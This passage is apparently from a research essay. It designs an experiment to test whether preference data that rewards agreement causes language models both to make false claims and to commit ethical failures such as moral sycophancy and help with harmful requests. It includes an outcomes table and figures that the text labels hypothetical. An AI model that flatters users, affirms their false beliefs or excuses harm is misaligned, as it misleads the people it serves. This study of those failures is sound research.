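The changes to agreement should apply only to factual comparisons. If the researchers also changed comparisons about personal conflicts, they would be correcting undeserved moral approval directly, so any improvement in it would be expected. Some comparisons, such as the one about forgery, belong to both groups. Researchers should leave these out of all four datasets or analyse them separately, because changing one label would otherwise act on both suspected causes. They would also need a control with the same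 number of random label changes, since noisier labels can weaken training in general.

To measure honesty failures, researchers could count false claims about facts supplied in the prompt and agreement with users' false beliefs. To measure ethical failures, they could count help with harmful requests and moral sycophancy, using the earlier checks for leniency and non-answers. The table shows the main possible outcomes.

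| Neutralizing agreement reduces | Neutralizing harm labels reduces | What it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Only honesty failures | Only ethical failures | The failures have separate sources in the preference data |
| Both | Only ethical failures | A preference for agreement contributes to both, and ethical failures also have a source of their own |
| Only honesty failures | Both | A preference for harmful help also makes the model less honest |
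| Both | Both | Each failure spreads into the other, or the two changes affected the same underlying preference |
| Honesty failures, while ethical failures rise | Either or both | Agreement was holding back some harmful behaviour, so correcting it creates a trade-off |
| Neither | Neither, even with both changes | The source is SFT or another preference, such as a liking for polished style |
| Neither | Neither, but both changes together reduce both | Either preference is enough to sustain both failures |

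The following figures are hypothetical. They show the share of test prompts on which each model fails.

| Model | False claims | Ethical failures |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 20% | 15% |
| Original comparisons | 40% | 35% |
| Agreement neutralized | 24% | 25% |
| Harm labels neutralized | 39% | 24% |
| Both neutralized | 23% | 15% |

In this example, ordinary preference training adds 20 points to each failure. Neutralizing agreement removes 16 of those points for false claims and 10 for ethical failures. Neutralizing the harm labels removes 11 points for ethical failures but only 1 for false claims. The preference for agreement would therefore be a partial common cause, accounting for most of the growth in dishonesty and about half of the growth in ethical failures. The preference for harmful help would explain most of the remaining growth in ethical failures.

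The model with both changes shows whether the two effects are independent. If $E$ is the rate of ethical failures, the interaction is

$$E_{\text{original}}-E_{\text{agreement}}-E_{\text{harm}}+E_{\text{both}}=35-25-24+15=1$$

A value near zero means the effects of the two changes are additive. A large negative value would mean their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, as in the last row of the table of outcomes. A large positive value would mean their effects overlap, so either change leaves little for the other to remove.

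With 1,000 test prompts per model, a 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points. The shared effect in this example would therefore be detectable, but the 1-point effect on false claims would not. The interaction is even less certain because it combines four measurements. Researchers would also have to train each version several times, because two runs on identical data can give different results.

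None of the studies discussed here trained all four models. Movva and colleagues came closest on the ethical side by reversing refusal labels, but they measured only a reward model. Hu and colleagues varied how many users rewarded harmful advice, but made no matching change to agreement about facts.

If neutralizing agreement did reduce both failures, the reward models from the same experiment could help explain why. Researchers would use the original and edited reward models to score pairs of moral replies, one excusing the user and one criticizing them. If the edited model favored the excuse less than the original did, the original had learned one rule covering facts and morals. If both models favored it equally but the finished assistant excused users less often, the language model had probably extended the habit of agreeing from facts to morals. Repeating the original training with an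 inoculation prompt would test the second explanation.
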